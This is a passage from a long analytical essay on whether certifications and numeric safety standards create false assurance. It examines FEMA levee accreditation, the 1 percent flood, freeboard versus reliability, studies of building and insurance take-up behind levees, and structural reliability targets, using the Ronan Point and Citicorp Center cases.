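5. FEMA accredits the levee and changes the map. The land behind it leaves the Special Flood Hazard Area and becomes "Zone X (shaded)", which FEMA's *Meeting the Criteria* describes as a moderate-hazard area.

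Once FEMA accredits a levee, owners of the land behind it with federally backed mortgages no longer have to buy flood insurance, and most of the federal flood insurance programme's building rules no longer apply. If FEMA does not accredit the levee, the land stays in the high-hazard zone.

No one in this chain promises that the levee will hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas*, as it stood in July 2026, a certification is not a "warranty or guarantee of performance". An engineer who certifies data states that they are accurate to the best of his or her knowledge, and one who certifies a structure states that its design follows sound practice for the 1 percent flood. FEMA relies on the engineer, and the lender and the homeowner rely on FEMA's map. These disclaimers are reasonable, because no engineer can guarantee that a bank of earth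 will hold, but the map's coloured zones don't show them.

A draft of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Certification of Levee Systems for the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2007) warns staff that certification does not address public safety, floods other than the 1 percent event, or the risk to residents from floods too big for the levee. On a web page of myths and facts archived in 2012, the Corps told the public that the 1 percent event decides insurance requirements and "is not a safety standard". It was correcting the myth that people behind a 100-year levee don't need flood insurance.

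The government requires flood insurance on one side of a line and not on the other, so a sensible person may conclude that people on the other side don't need it. An interagency committee that reviewed levee policy for FEMA in 2006 thought that this all-or-nothing treatment greatly understated the residual risk behind certified levees, and that FEMA did not adequately explain that risk to people who used its maps.

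A levee's certification can also become outdated. The 2006 committee found that the protection behind many certified levees declines over time as burrowing animals and tree roots damage the bank, the ground sinks, the river changes or the owner neglects maintenance. It also found that FEMA had no regular way of checking for this. In its 2007 draft, the Corps limited its own certifications to ten years and refused to certify any levee that would need emergency work, such as sandbagging, to hold back the 1 percent flood.

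### Stating reliability as a probability

Three feet of freeboard is a rule of thumb, and in 1992 the Corps proposed something more exact. Its engineers would estimate how uncertain they were about the size of each flood and about how high the water would rise, and from this they would calculate a levee's chance of being overtopped. The dispute that followed, told in the National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000), turned on two probabilities that are easy to confuse:

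- **Annual exceedance probability** is the chance that the water goes over the levee in any given year, counting floods of all sizes.
- **Conditional non-exceedance probability**, which the agencies also called reliability, is the chance that the levee would contain the 1 percent flood if that flood came.

Suppose the best estimate is that the 1 percent flood will crest at 20 feet, give or take 2 feet. A levee 20 feet high has roughly a 1 percent chance of being overtopped each year. But if the 1 percent flood arrives, the water has about an even chance of rising above 20 feet. The levee would therefore pass a test based on its annual chance of being overtopped, but do poorly on one based on its chance of containing the 1 percent flood.

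FEMA at first liked the annual figure. In an April 1993 letter reprinted by the National Research Council, an assistant administrator suggested that the Corps could fill in the percentage chance of overtopping in any year, and FEMA would credit the levee if that chance was below 1 percent. He preferred this to a certificate with a qualification such as "90 percent reliable". FEMA's map cannot show a qualification, and many states had laws requiring a fixed number of feet.

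Then FEMA looked at the results for 12 Corps projects. The new criterion produced levees with only 0.1 to 1.5 feet of freeboard, which would contain the 1 percent flood with 50 to 75 percent reliability. In March 1996 FEMA's Richard Krimm withdrew the 1993 letter. He also worried that the Corps and private engineers would build levees to very different heights for the same flood.

The compromise of 1997 kept the three feet and put limits around it. If a levee with three feet of freeboard had less than 90 percent reliability, it had to be higher. If it had more than 95 percent, the Corps could certify it at the lower height that gave 95 percent. The Council's committee had data on 13 projects, and these five show how much the old rule had hidden:

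| Levee | Chance that 3 feet of freeboard contains the 1% flood | Freeboard needed under the 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|
| East Peoria, Illinois | 45.3% | 5.6 feet |
| Sny Island, Illinois | 56.7% | 5.8 feet |
| Pender, Nebraska | 76.3% | 4.6 feet |
| American River, California | 91.9% | 3.0 feet |
| Hamburg, Iowa | 99.9% | 1.6 feet |

Under the three-foot rule, all five levees could have received the same certificate. East Peoria's would have been more likely than not to fail to contain the 1 percent flood, the event the certificate covers, and the committee feared that a town in that position would be "lured into complacency". Hamburg would have paid for a higher levee than the standard required.

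On average, though, the crude rule did well. The typical levee in the sample with three feet of freeboard had about a 1 in 230 chance of being overtopped each year. Over 30 years, that is a 12 percent chance, less than half the 26 percent chance of a 1 percent flood. The committee says that thirteen projects are too few to generalise from, and its figures mainly concern overtopping. Still, a certified levee was usually a bit safer than the standard implied, but residents had no way of knowing whether theirs was more like Hamburg's or East Peoria's.

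The committee thought that the 1997 rule was an improvement but "awkward and confusing to the public". It also objected that the rule considered only the 1 percent flood. A 90-year flood with strong wind might send waves over a levee that a 110-year flood in calm weather would not overtop. The committee wanted a single figure for the yearly chance that the system fails for any reason, including weak foundations. It suggested about 1 in 230 because that was the typical protection people already had. It added that how much protection to require was a political judgement.

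FEMA's rule, Section 65.10, did not change from 1985 until at least 2013, and FEMA's *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping* (2023) still lists freeboard first among its accreditation requirements. The Corps, in its 2007 draft, replaced a minimum freeboard with a calculated assurance of containing the flood. A levee's certification may therefore rest on either method, depending on who certified it, and the map does not show which.

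### Pressure to keep accreditation

In 2003 FEMA began replacing its maps with digital ones, and its staff soon suspected that many levees on the old maps would not pass a check. On 22 August 2005, a week before Hurricane Katrina, FEMA told its mapmakers to check credited levees against the 1985 criteria. The interagency committee reported the following year that many of these levees had never been checked this way.

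Levee owners and towns objected strongly. FEMA responded in 2006 by creating a provisional status, which gave an owner 24 months to produce the documents while the land stayed out of the flood zone. This was fair to owners who had good levees but poorly kept records. It also meant that a map could show land as protected for up to two years based on the owner's promise to find the evidence.

By 2010 about 20,350 of the country's roughly 30,000 miles of known levees were not accredited, according to Scientific American's *When the Levee Breaks*. Nobody had shown FEMA that these levees could withstand the 1 percent flood, though they were not necessarily about to collapse. FEMA mapped the land behind them as if they did not exist.

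In February 2011, 27 senators and 49 members of the House wrote to FEMA to complain that this practice was devaluing property and eroding trust in the maps. Their complaint had merit because a levee that would hold back a 50-year flood reduces risk, and a map that omits this protection is inaccurate. FEMA's administrator agreed to replace the method with more detailed models. He told a Senate committee that mapping people as either in or out of the hazard area had given the programme a credibility problem. Others feared that the change would open more flood-prone land to building.

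The same pressure can keep levees accredited when they should lose that status. Eli Lehrer of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, told *Scientific American* that many levees "should be decertified but aren't, and everybody knows that". He hoped that finer maps would lead towns to lobby less, since less would depend on a single yes-or-no decision. He named no levees, so this is one observer's opinion, but the incentive to lobby is clear.

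The most specific accusation concerns Dallas. *Flood Safety in America and Here Is Sort of an Exercise in Mass Self-Delusion*, an opinion column in the Dallas Observer, says that after Katrina the Corps found the city's Trinity River levees too weak to meet even the flood insurance standard. The finding threatened plans for a highway between the levees. Dallas joined other cities in lobbying Congress, and the Corps then carried out a "reassessment of risk" that, according to the column, found the levees safe for the next 100,000 years.

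The column cites no Corps document for that claim, and the figure looks garbled. An engineer might estimate that some kind of failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, and a reader could mistake this for 100,000 years of safety, just as people take the 100-year flood to mean a century without flooding. The two findings also need not conflict, since a levee can fall short of the certification criteria and still be unlikely to fail. The sequence of events is a good reason to ask for the Corps's calculations and assumptions, but it doesn't prove that lobbying changed the answer.

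### New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. It killed more than 1,700 people in all, and much of New Orleans flooded when its levees and floodwalls failed. The National Research Council puts the cost to the flood insurance programme at more than $17 billion, from over 212,000 claims that year.

The Corps had designed the New Orleans system for the Standard Project Hurricane, not the 1 percent flood, although the disaster is sometimes taken as proof that the 1 percent standard is too low. The Standard Project Hurricane was related to the standard project flood and was meant to represent the most severe storm reasonably characteristic of the region. Experts had been urging this more demanding kind of standard for cities, but it did not prevent the disaster in New Orleans.

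In many places the storm surge was higher than the levees, and the water ran over the top and washed them away. But the official engineering inquiry, by the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, found that some floodwalls broke before the water reached the level they were designed for, because the soil supporting them gave way. Anyone who compared the height of those walls with the expected height of the water would have concluded they were adequate.

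A levee's height is a good measure of protection only if the levee holds. The formal criteria cover foundations, but the debate of the 1990s was almost entirely about feet of freeboard and the chance of overtopping. The Council's committee objected to this in 2000, five years before Katrina. It warned that certification did not deal fully with uncertainty about soils and foundations, and that engineers should consider failure at any point along a levee, because a single breach is enough to let water through. During Katrina, walls failed at water levels below the existing design flood, so designing for a higher flood would not have fixed them.

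The Corps rebuilt the New Orleans system to withstand a storm surge with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, the level the insurance programme recognises. A year before Katrina, Krimm, who had signed FEMA's 1996 letter, wrote that if he were running the programme again he would require the 500-year standard on the coast.

Even the 1 percent level is hard to maintain. The ground under New Orleans is sinking and the sea is rising, so the walls stand lower relative to the water each year until someone raises them. Inland, new roofs and car parks send rain into rivers faster, and a warmer climate is likely to bring heavier storms. According to preliminary findings from a FEMA study, reported in *Scientific American*, the country's floodplains would grow by about 45 percent.

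A levee's chance of being overtopped can rise even if the levee stays as the engineer certified it. If the annual chance of a flood reaching its top rises from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years rises from 26 to 45 percent. Platt imagines the 1 percent flood becoming a 5 percent flood as car parks cover land upstream, which would raise the 30-year chance to 79 percent. The land behind the levee stays in Zone X until FEMA restudies the river and redraws the map.

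## How the flood line changes building and insurance

Accreditation frees the land behind a levee from most building rules and from the insurance requirement. More people may then build there and fewer may buy insurance, so a flood too big for the levee could do far more damage than it would have before. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, calls the general pattern the safe development paradox, in which the government's attempts to make hazardous areas safer attract building and raise the possible losses.

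People who build behind a levee or drop their flood insurance may do so because the levee keeps out many floods or because it is certified. Only a response to the certification would show that a numeric safety threshold creates false assurance, and most of the research can't separate the two reasons.

In a passage on the losses in New Orleans, quoted in Beatley's *Planning for Coastal Resilience* (2009), Burby reports that protecting existing development supplied only 21 percent of the benefits needed to justify the city's levee project. The other 79 percent was to come from new development that the levees would make feasible. The new building was therefore foreseen, and it made up most of the case for the project. It also had little to do with certificates, since federal support for the levees grew after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, three years before the flood insurance programme existed.

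Burby also describes a "local government paradox", in which a town's residents suffer most in a disaster but its officials do too little to limit the damage. He argues that towns can reduce their losses by planning for hazards, even where levees have attracted building.

### Building behind levees

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimated how much building levees attract by comparing the change in home building where new levees went up with the change in areas without levee protection. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 percent. A separate analysis of more recent building found that the effect lasted for decades but weakened with time.

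In a broader study, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined data on thousands of levees from a national database with about 70 years of annual land-use records. They aligned the records by the year each levee was finished and compared the floodplain behind it with the surrounding county. Urban growth sped up more behind the levees than in the county as a whole.

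The pattern was stronger in the central and western United States, and in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built. The researchers also think laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the pattern. If the flood insurance programme contributed to that reversal, the 1 percent standard has discouraged some building as well as encouraging some.

Ding, Lin and colleagues infer that people came to see floodplains as more habitable, but land-use records show only where people built. A developer who knew exactly how large a flood the levee could hold back might have built just as much.

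Accreditation played a more visible part in Yuba County, California, where local agencies extended the levees and added embankments between 2004 and 2011. *The levee effect revisited* (Hutton, Tobin and Montz, 2019) traces the county's growth from 1980 to 2015 using census data, land cover, flood maps and development plans. The town of Olivehurst grew quickly and its houses rose in value, despite a history of floods caused partly by failed defences. The paper attributes the growth to the supply of land, population pressure, recertification of the levees and the end of the insurance requirement.

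Two of those causes come from the certificate, but neither requires anyone to believe that Olivehurst is safe. A buyer who worries about floods still benefits from not having to insure, as does a builder from looser rules. Some of the new communities were also built in anticipation of better levees, before any certificate could have reassured people. A study of one county can't show how much each cause contributed. The danger is still real, and in February 2017 more than 180,000 people in the region had to leave their homes because of doubts about the Oroville Dam, which spills into the Feather River.

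### Building beside the line

Even along rivers without levees, the flood line alone can affect building. A national study of more than 2,300 counties, summarised by the US Geological Survey (USGS), found that 24 percent of development lies within 250 metres of a high-risk flood zone. If policies stay the same, the researchers expect 22 percent of new development up to 2060 to go there. They see this as an example of the safe development paradox, because building is cheaper just outside the line and people assume the land there is safe.

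Clustering alone is weak evidence for that explanation, since people settled beside rivers long before anyone drew flood maps. The study found that buildings and other development covered 15 percent of the land within 250 metres of the line in 2019, against 4 percent of land more than 2 kilometres away. But from 2001 to 2019, the developed area grew by 17 to 20 percent in every band outside the floodplain, including 18 percent in the nearest one. If the line were attracting builders to its edge, the nearest band should have grown faster than the others. Growth inside the floodplain was only 13 percent, which suggests that the line discouraged some building there without concentrating it just outside.

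Poteet (2024), in *The Effects of Flood Zone Designations on Land Development*, studied Harris County, Texas, which contains Houston. She divided the county into squares 30 metres across and compared those just inside the flood line with those just outside. There were 64 percent fewer buildings just inside the line, although elevation, wetlands and farmland did not change abruptly there. She found no sign that builders had moved construction to just outside the line, because building density outside it fell closer to the line.

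The 64 percent estimate is probably too high. Poteet counted all standing buildings, some of which may be older than the map. She also notes that parts of the line run along parks and bayous, where nobody would have built anyway, and that leaving these out would probably shrink the estimate. She cites an earlier study of Miami-Dade County, Florida, that found a fall of only 9 percent. Both results suggest that the line works as its designers intended, at least on the regulated side.

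When Hurricane Harvey flooded the county in 2017, nearly three quarters of the damaged homes stood outside the high-hazard zone, according to an analysis that Poteet cites. By her figures, about four fifths of the county's land is also outside the zone, and that land has more buildings per acre, so homes inside the zone were more likely to be damaged than homes outside it. The line was still a poor guide, because homeowners outside the zone had no good reason to feel safe.

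### Separating the levee from the certificate

A levee can be accredited years after it is completed, and many levees are never accredited. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, used this gap to study how completion and accreditation each affect flood insurance take-up, the number of policies per home, using data from 1980 to 2022. They took completion dates from the national database and accreditation dates from FEMA's letters revising its maps.

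Towns that build levees tend to differ in wealth and flood risk from towns that never do, so the researchers compared places that had just gained a levee with places that would gain one at least four years later. Flood insurance take-up had followed similar trends in the two groups before construction. Over the three years afterward, it fell by 1.6 percentage points where the 165 new levees were built, a fifth of the starting level of 8 percent.

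The effect of accreditation was harder to isolate because insurance take-up was already falling when FEMA accredited the levees, probably because of their construction. The researchers therefore estimated the effects of construction and accreditation together, using 40 levees for which they knew both dates. Construction again reduced take-up. The estimate for accreditation was a small rise that they could not distinguish from zero, so they concluded that accreditation "does not further change" take-up.

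Vinnakota (2024), in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*, revised the analysis the following year. She used the same 40 levees but allowed separately for the time since construction and the time since accreditation. The rise after accreditation became larger:

| Change in take-up | 2023 draft | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| After construction, 165 levees | −1.6 points, from 8% | −1.6 points, from 8% |
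| After construction, 40 levees | −3.2 points, from 5.1% | −3.2 points, from 5.1% |
| After accreditation, same 40 levees | +1.7 points | +2.4 points |
| Approximate 95% range for accreditation | −1.0 to +4.4 points | −0.3 to +5.1 points |

In the revised version, construction and accreditation together reduce take-up by 16 percent. Both estimates for the 40 levees are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser test than researchers usually apply.

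These results weaken the claim that the certificate itself creates false assurance. If homeowners took accreditation as proof of safety, take-up should have fallen again when FEMA redrew the map, especially as many of them no longer had to insure. Neither version finds a second fall. People seem to drop their insurance when the levee is built, which is also when their risk falls. Some may be overconfident, but buying less insurance can be sensible when the risk is smaller.

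The evidence against a certificate effect is limited. The ranges in the table are wide, and the 2023 draft's range includes a further fall of 1 point, about a fifth of the starting level. "No further change" therefore means only that the researchers did not detect one. They also counted a whole town as protected if any part of it lay behind the levee, so including people on dry ground elsewhere in town makes any effect look smaller.

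A bigger difficulty is that accreditation can affect take-up in several ways at once. It lowers the price of insurance, which should raise take-up, and ends the requirement to buy it, which should lower take-up. If accreditation also reassures people, that should lower take-up further. The researchers observe only the net effect. Suppose the lower price added 5 points, the end of the requirement took away 1.5 and reassurance took away 1.1. Take-up would rise by 2.4 points, the same as if the lower price had added 2.4 and nothing else had mattered.

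Vinnakota thinks the price explains the rise. She notes that the requirement was weakly enforced (by one estimate, fewer than half of households in the high-hazard zone had a policy in 2019), so ending it may not have mattered much. If it did matter, she adds, the price effect must be larger than her estimate. She does not include reassurance among the effects of accreditation, but the same reasoning applies to it, and a strong enough price effect could hide it completely.

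The price effect may well be strong, because the discount from accreditation may be much bigger for some households than the average suggests. In a related analysis, Vinnakota found that the average premium people paid fell by about $100, or roughly a tenth, after accreditation. It would be surprising if so small a discount raised take-up by nearly half, but the average depends partly on who keeps buying insurance. Stanford Woods Institute's *Levee accreditation and its links to insurance costs in California* (2026) reports that from 2009 to 2020, California households behind non-accredited levees paid about twice what they would have paid had FEMA accredited the levees.

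The effects of construction and accreditation are also hard to tell apart because more than half of the levees with both dates known were accredited within five years of completion. Residents who expect accreditation may respond to it early, and the researchers would then count that response as an effect of construction. The estimate for the 165 levees doesn't separate the effect of accreditation, so the 20 percent drop is not purely a response to the wall.

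A cleaner test would use owners who never had to insure, such as those without a mortgage, and levees whose accreditation barely changed the price of insurance. Such levees may be easier to find now, because FEMA has changed how it sets premiums and the price gap has narrowed. If take-up still fell after accreditation in those cases, reassurance would be a much more likely explanation.

### What residents and officials believe

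Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands “protected” by 100-year levees*, surveyed residents of a new subdivision in Stockton, California, about how they understood their flood risk, which insurance records don't show. Levees in that region protect land below sea level. Once a levee is certified for the 1 percent flood, the land behind it counts as outside the official floodplain, so nobody told the residents that they could be flooded. According to Vinnakota's summary, the survey is part of the evidence that homeowners systematically misunderstand the risk that remains behind levees.

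The Stockton findings are more direct evidence of false assurance than any count of houses or policies, but they come from one subdivision and don't show that the levee's certificate caused the misunderstanding. The National Research Council found that people generally underestimate flood risk, so Stockton's residents might have been just as mistaken behind an uncertified levee, or with no levee at all. A survey that asked the same questions of people with and without a certified levee would help show whether the certificate made a difference.

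A resident's accurate belief about flood risk can also become wrong before the mortgage is paid off. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) reports modelling which indicates that a 1-in-200-year flood would overtop the levees protecting about 3,000 properties in the Australian city of Launceston. By 2050, because of climate change, a 1-in-100-year flood would be enough.

Officials sometimes describe accreditation as if it were a finding of safety. When levees in West Monroe, Louisiana, were accredited in 2014, the mayor told reporters that it was "a great comfort to know that these levees are sound" (Insurance Journal, 2014). He had some reason to say this, because engineers had to check the levees' structure as well as their height, but accreditation doesn't guarantee that a levee will hold. He also said that accreditation would save people a lot of money, which was more likely to be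 true.

FEMA's *Reduce Your Risk*, written for local officials, says that once flood insurance becomes optional, "many will wonder if they still need this coverage", and urges officials to recommend it. It adds that more than 20 percent of flood claims come from moderate-to-low hazard areas. This shows that the risk there isn't zero, but a homeowner can't use the figure to estimate that risk without knowing how many insured homes those areas contain.

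### When more building is worth the risk

Attracting people to a floodplain is not always a mistake. Whether it raises the average yearly loss depends on how much the levee cuts the chance of a flood, how many houses follow, and how badly each would be damaged. Take an imaginary town of 100 houses that floods, on average, once in 25 years:

| | Houses | Yearly chance of flood | Damage per house | Average loss per year | Loss in one flood |
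|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 4% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $10 million |
| Levee, no new building | 100 | 0.5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Levee, and the town grows | 400 | 0.5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $40 million |
| Levee, growth, and more damage per house | 400 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $80 million |

The paradox holds in the third row, where the worst flood now costs four times as much, even though the average yearly loss has halved and 300 more families have somewhere to live. In the last row, each house suffers twice the damage, perhaps because builders no longer had to raise the floors. The worst flood then costs eight times as much, and the levee saves nothing on average. Both rows fit Burby's claim, because it is about the potential for catastrophe.

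House prices suggest that people value the protection levees provide. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeat sales of the same homes and found that levees raised values by 3 percent in the areas they protect and lowered them by 1 percent in nearby areas where they made flooding worse. But prices depend on what buyers believe, so if buyers underestimate the remaining risk, the 3 percent overstates what the levee is worth to them.

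Vinnakota instead estimated the benefit of levees from the flood damage they prevent. By her figures, each mile of levee in her sample prevents about $4.5 million of damage a year and costs about $61 million to build, so it would pay for itself in 13 or 14 years, ignoring upkeep and interest. She assumed that land behind a levee suffers the same average damage as other land in the lower-hazard zone. She thinks this understates the benefit, because most of the levees she studied offer better protection than the assumption implies. It could also overstate the benefit, since a breach can release deep water into a neighbourhood that has never prepared for a flood.

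The size of the levee effect in a given town may depend mostly on things nobody has measured there. In *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2024) modelled a coastal area, varying the flood hazard, the strength of the levee and how households decide where to live. In the model, the damage from extreme floods after levee construction was highly sensitive to how households behaved towards flooding and to whether the levee breached. They suggest that city officials who account for both may be able to let a city grow while making it more resilient.

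## What compliance with a structural code covers

Levees with the same three feet of freeboard differed greatly in the protection they gave, and the traditional margin in structural engineering, the factor of safety, has a similar weakness. The factor is a structure's strength divided by the load on it, so a beam that can carry 200 tonnes and has to carry 100 has a factor of 2. But the strength and the load are both averages, because steel and concrete vary from batch to batch and nobody knows exactly how hard the wind will blow.

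The reliability index, written β (beta), takes this variation into account. It is the margin between strength and load, measured in standard deviations of that margin:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the formula assumes that strength and load vary independently. If both also follow a normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. Here are two beams with the same factor of safety:

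| | Beam A | Beam B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Factor of safety | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of load | 15 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 25 | 50 |
| Reliability index β | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of failure | about 3 in 100,000 | about 2 in 100 |

Beam B is about 700 times as likely to fail as beam A, but an inspector who checked only the factor of safety would pass both. If its variation stayed the same, beam B would need a mean strength of 300, and so a factor of 3, to be as reliable as beam A.

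The reliability index, β, is better for comparing designs than for predicting how many will fail. At a β of 4, the calculated chance of failure depends on extremely high loads and extremely low strengths, and engineers have few measurements of either. If violent storms are more common than a normal distribution implies, the true chance of failure is higher than the calculated one.

### Target reliabilities

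Modern codes start from a target for β. *Target Reliability*, part of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert group, proposes yearly targets based on costs and benefits. The lowest is 3.1, or about 1 failure in 1,000, for structures whose collapse would do little harm and where extra safety is expensive. The highest is 4.7, or about 1 in a million, for structures whose collapse would be very serious and where extra safety is cheap. The most common target is 4.2, or about 1 in 100,000. The committee advises lower targets for existing buildings, because strengthening a finished building usually costs more than designing a stronger one. An old building and a new one can therefore both meet their targets without being equally safe.

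Most designers never calculate β. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* explains that partial safety factors derived from reliability analysis keep the design procedure simple. A designer uses these factors to increase the loads and reduce the strengths, then checks that each part of the structure still passes. The result doesn't include the probability on which the factors are based.

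The target also usually applies to one part at a time. Engineers design each component of a steel frame to meet a target, but they don't routinely calculate the reliability of the whole building, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1130-2-500*. Suppose a building would fall if any one of its 100 members failed, and each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year. The building's chance of falling in a year would be about 1 in 1,000. If the frame can shift the load from a failed member to its neighbours, the building may be safer than any single part.

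"Safe" in these targets mostly means that the building stays up and people survive. *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a guide by the software company ideCAD to the main American loading standard, gives a 10 percent limit on the chance that an ordinary building collapses in the most severe earthquake designers have to consider. The standard's table, as reproduced in the guide, also allows a 25 percent chance of a failure that could endanger individual lives. For the most important class of buildings, the figures are 2.5 and 10 percent. The guide describes the standard's reliability values as "notional", meaning that they represent the code committee's intent and nobody has validated them by experience.

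For most of the United States, the target is a 1 percent chance of collapse from earthquakes in 50 years. That is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twenty times the most common JCSS target. JCSS accepts lower reliability where loads are very uncertain, as in earthquakes, because higher reliability would cost too much. A building may perform just as its designers intended in an earthquake and still never be usable again, which would surprise many owners.

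### Errors outside the calculation

JCSS states that its targets are for structures "as designed (not as built)" and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance. It assumes that supervision and checking will prevent gross errors, such as a designer forgetting a load or a builder leaving out the bolts. This exclusion is reasonable, because gross errors don't vary around an average and nobody can calculate a standard deviation for them. But the calculated probability therefore leaves out what seems to be the main cause of collapse.

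*Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) draws on investigations of more than 400 collapses, incidents and cases of serious damage over four centuries. The cause was most often a gross human error rather than an unlucky combination of normal variations in load and strength, and errors in construction were more common than errors in design. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* likewise attributes the clear majority of failures to causes other than unexpectedly high loads or weak materials. Investigators may be more likely to examine a blunder than a roof that collapsed under record snow, and some of the 400 cases involve very old building practices, but the sample would have to be very skewed to reverse the finding.

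If four in five collapses come from error and the calculated rate of 1 in 100,000 a year accounts for the rest, the real rate is 5 in 100,000. Adding enough steel to halve the calculated rate would prevent one collapse in ten, while halving the errors would prevent four in ten. This slightly overstates the difference, because extra steel also helps structures survive some mistakes. But to reduce collapses, a regulator would probably do better to pay for more checking than to raise the target.

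### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London, made of prefabricated concrete panels that carried the weight without a separate frame. Early on 16 May 1968, two months after it opened, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match and ignited gas leaking from a faulty cooker connection. The explosion blew out the wall panels supporting the floor above. That floor fell, the walls and floors over it followed, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building. Four people died and 17 were injured, according to *From Ronan Point to Grenfell*, a lecture by the English appeal judge Coulson (2023).

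Engineers call this progressive collapse, because one local failure sets off a chain of others. The public inquiry, led by the barrister Hugh Griffiths, compared a panel building without adequate connections to a tower made from "a pack of stiff cards". It found that Ronan Point was not an acceptable building, although its design complied with the local byelaws, which matched the national regulations in all material respects. Designers had to show that the walls could carry the expected loads, but no rule required them to consider what would happen if one wall failed.

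The inquiry's explanation, quoted in Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), was a "blind spot" among many people involved in this type of construction. The designers had come to believe that a building that complied with the regulations and codes of practice "must be deemed safe". This is unusually direct evidence of false assurance, from a tribunal that had held hearings on the collapse. But according to The Construction Index's *Burning questions for structural designers*, the inquiry also criticised the industry for appearing to treat compliance as a "tiresome formality". People who trust the rules to keep a building up don't usually think of them as a formality. The inquiry may have been describing different people, some who misjudged what the rules covered and some who only wanted the paperwork finished.

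The government had also relied on that paperwork. Anthony Greenwood, the housing minister, told Parliament that the local authority had supplied the usual certificate of compliance with the byelaws. He said the requirements had turned out to be unsatisfactory, but that this was "the product of hindsight" and nobody had failed at the time (Hansard, 1968).

Greenwood was only partly right about hindsight. In 1959 the committee responsible for the model byelaws considered whether very tall buildings needed special rules and decided they did not. In July 1967 a European committee of concrete experts warned its members about progressive collapse in panel buildings. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1968), a senior member of Britain's Building Research Station sat on the European committee, and copies of the warning were circulating within weeks. By then it was very late to redesign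 Ronan Point, which opened the following March, but there was still time to warn its owners.

Some of the numbers in the rules were also out of date. The designers had used a 1952 code and allowed for winds of 63 mph, although a wind of 105 mph could be expected at a height of 200 feet about once in 60 years, according to a case study from UNC Charlotte. Because wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, the stronger wind would push nearly three times as hard. A higher wind speed in the code would have corrected this, but the code still would not have required designers to consider what would happen if the building lost a wall.

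### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York completed in 1977, is a harder case to judge. A church stood on one corner of the site, so the engineer William LeMessurier put one of the tower's four columns under the middle of each side, leaving no columns under the corners. Diagonal braces carried the wind load to the columns. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, reports that the city's code required a check only for winds blowing straight at a face of the building, and that LeMessurier had done that check.

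In 1978, after a student telephoned to ask about the columns, LeMessurier calculated that winds blowing at a corner of the building would increase the force in some of the braces by 40 percent. He had recently learned that the builders had bolted the brace joints instead of welding them as he had specified, and he found that the force on the bolts would increase by 160 percent.

The jump from 40 to 160 percent comes from subtracting one force from another, just as β is more informative than the factor of safety because it subtracts load from strength. Gravity presses the joints together, so the bolts resist only the part of the wind's pull that gravity doesn't cancel. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and gravity presses with 75, which leaves 25 for the bolts. If the pull rises to 140, the bolts have to hold 65, or 160 percent more. Steel designers normally add a safety factor to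 allow for this, but LeMessurier's team had classified the braces as trusses, which were exempt, rather than columns.

LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint would occur about once every 16 years. The tower had a 410-ton concrete block on springs to reduce swaying. With the block running, the estimate was once every 55 years, but the block needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night while tenants kept using the building by day.

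Neither the code nor the city's approval process had prompted the second look. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis identifies himself as the student who telephoned. He says he was then a first-year architecture student who "knew nothing about quartering wind loads", the loads from wind that hits a building's corner.

For decades, engineering teachers used the story as a lesson in owning up to a dangerous mistake. Then engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) questioned whether corner winds had been a danger. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base Columns*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) used wind-tunnel pressures measured a thousand times a second at 500 points on a model of similar proportions. They applied these pressures to a computer model of a tower like Citicorp's. Corner winds were less demanding than face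 winds. The most heavily loaded brace they examined reached 82 percent of its capacity in a face wind and 61 percent in a corner wind. NIST's *Blown Away* concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds would also have been safe in corner winds, whether bolted or welded, and that strengthening the braces would have been unnecessary.

In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier appears to have mistakenly treated a corner wind as two full face winds that peak together, although they don't. Adding them doubles the force in some braces and cancels it in others. In 1975, tests on a model of the tower and its neighbouring buildings had already shown that face winds had a stronger tipping effect on the tower than corner winds.

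The current American standard has a rule for wind acting on two sides of a building at once, with each load counted at 75 percent of its full value. This would still put 50 percent more force in some braces than wind on one face alone, by the simple addition that Duthinh describes. A designer following the rule today would therefore have to consider the case that LeMessurier left out, even if a wind-tunnel test later showed it to be harmless.

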